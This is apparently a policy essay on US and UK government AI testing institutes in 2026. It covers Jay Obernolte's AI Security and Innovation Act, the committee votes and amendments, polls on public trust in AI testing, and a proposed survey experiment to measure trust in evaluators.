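Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" on 10 June 2026, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported the pause. The tests would cover risks including hacking and biological weapons. In 2024 Anthropic had signed a letter supporting a particular government institute, but "a qualified third party" could mean either CAISI or a private auditor.

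People can support a tester without supporting its reports, as the White House has done. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Five months later administration officials told the centre to stop publishing. The two positions are compatible if the government mainly wants private advice from a tester.

### Obernolte's bill

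The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, who had asked Kratsios about CAISI's resources, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June, nine days after the Journal's report. The American Institute of Physics's record of the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would establish the centre in law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI.

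The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the version before the committee's changes, keeps testing voluntary and gives the centre's director no power to regulate. It authorises $20 million a year, and the centre would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The centre would run classified and unclassified tests of models from the United States and from foreign adversaries. Its director would be entitled to join any White House process on AI policy. That right would have helped CAISI in the summer of 2026, when the White House reportedly shut it out of AI policy meetings.

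The bill would modestly change the rules on publication. The centre would have to publish its standards and guidelines, but the director "may" publish an evaluation if he thinks it appropriate. Because the bill gives that decision to the director, the White House would find it harder to justify an order about publication. But the commerce secretary would choose the director, and the bill would not stop the secretary from dismissing one who publishes something unwelcome.

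Another clause, which might matter more, would bar the centre from publishing information a developer had provided unless the developer consented. It is unclear whether this would cover a score the centre obtained by testing a model the developer had lent it. If it did, American companies could veto reports on their unreleased models, while Chinese developers whose models anyone can download would have no veto. The bill could then make the imbalance between the centre's reports on Chinese and American models part of the law.

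The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none. At least six members who voted on other bills that day did not vote on this one, but they were probably out of the room, since three other bills also passed 29–0. Of the ten bills the committee approved, seven gave NIST new work on AI or data centres, and none of these drew more than one opposing vote. Six of the committee's members had criticised NIST in December 2023 over its plans for AI safety grants, but the votes suggest that the committee still considered NIST the right place for measurement.

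The committee accepted amendments from several members that added research on interpretability, standards for AI agents, and assessments of how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Pessimists would especially welcome the last of these. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, proposed child-safety assessments, which are closer to the concerns of present-harms critics, but she withdrew the amendment. None of the listed amendments would have required the centre to publish its evaluations, although the pause had been public for more than two weeks.

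The main disagreement was over how much money to add. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, ten times the maximum Congress had allowed the centre for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also tried to remove a limit of 15 on the experts the centre could hire outside the normal rules on appointments and pay. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, thought funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he didn't want the question to hold up the bill (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*).

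The bill seems to have stalled after that. In early August, the legislation tracker Modern Action still listed the committee vote as the latest action.

Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on broader legislation. Their early June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It had not become law by early December (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

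Cybersecurity Dive describes a bill from the same pair under which CAISI would certify the auditors and receive their reports. That role would be much closer to regulation than anything the 66 signers requested, and some of the companies that supported a voluntary laboratory in 2024 might not support it.

### What the polls asked

Two American polls from the autumn of 2026 provide a little evidence, though neither pollster's published findings include trust in the US centre. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet "independent safety standards" even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

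Quinnipiac's totals also give a minimum for support among people who aren't worried. A quarter of adults were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. Of all adults, 14% did not support the standards, including those who gave no opinion. Even if all of them were in the unconcerned quarter, the remaining 11 percentage points of that group supported the standards. So at least 44% of unconcerned adults wanted them, and the true share is probably higher.

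But "independent" could mean a government laboratory, a university or a nonprofit, and respondents could each imagine the one they preferred. A further 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. They would presumably accept an evaluation from someone, but Quinnipiac's summary doesn't identify whom.

The other poll is more discouraging for a centre that now answers informally to the White House. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% in the same poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The two figures add up to about 147%, so at least about 47% of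 adults must have held both views.

People in both parties were concerned about AI in that poll, and few people thought either party handled the subject better. This might help a tester that both parties support, as the House committee's vote suggests they do. It might also mean people distrust both parties about equally.

No well-known survey in either country appears to compare trust in UK AISI or the US centre between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who don't. The British evidence is also indirect. For example, the 60 lawmakers who protested in 2025 about Google's late delivery of a model evidently wanted government testing.

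### Trust, or a bid for influence

Writing in National Review, Paul Winfree alleged regulatory capture. That implies a simpler explanation for the 2024 letter, which is that the signers hoped to shape the institute. He called the signers titans of the AI industry and overlooked the 21 nonprofits, think tanks and universities among them, but they may have had the same hope. The Center for AI Policy soon asked Congress to give US AISI formal legal authority, while ITI hoped for voluntary standards that would encourage people to buy AI. Both could support the institute because it was less than a year old and either might still get what it wanted.

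A camp's support would be better evidence of trust if it continued after the camp had lost influence. Obernolte's support comes fairly close to this. In 2024, when Biden's appointees ran the institute, he and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led a bill to establish it. He led another in 2026, when Trump's ran it, so he doesn't seem to have cared much whose appointees were in charge. But he had influence over the institute, because he wrote the terms of the 2026 bill.

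Companies could show trust by giving up control. A developer that promised to hand over every new model, and to accept publication of the results without seeing them first, would run a real risk if the tester were unfair. Signing a letter carries almost no risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed one in 2024 while free to end their testing agreements without penalty.

The cheapest way to check whether everyone else trusts the institutes would be an experiment. A pollster could ask people how dangerous they think AI is, then show each person one short finding about a new model. Some would read that the model had broken into a protected network, and others that it had tried and failed. The pollster would attribute the finding at random to UK AISI, the model's developer or a university, and then repeat the first question. If UK AISI's name made both worried and unworried people more willing to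 accept a finding they didn't expect, that would be evidence that both groups trust it. If people changed their minds only when the finding supported what they already thought, the name would have had no effect.
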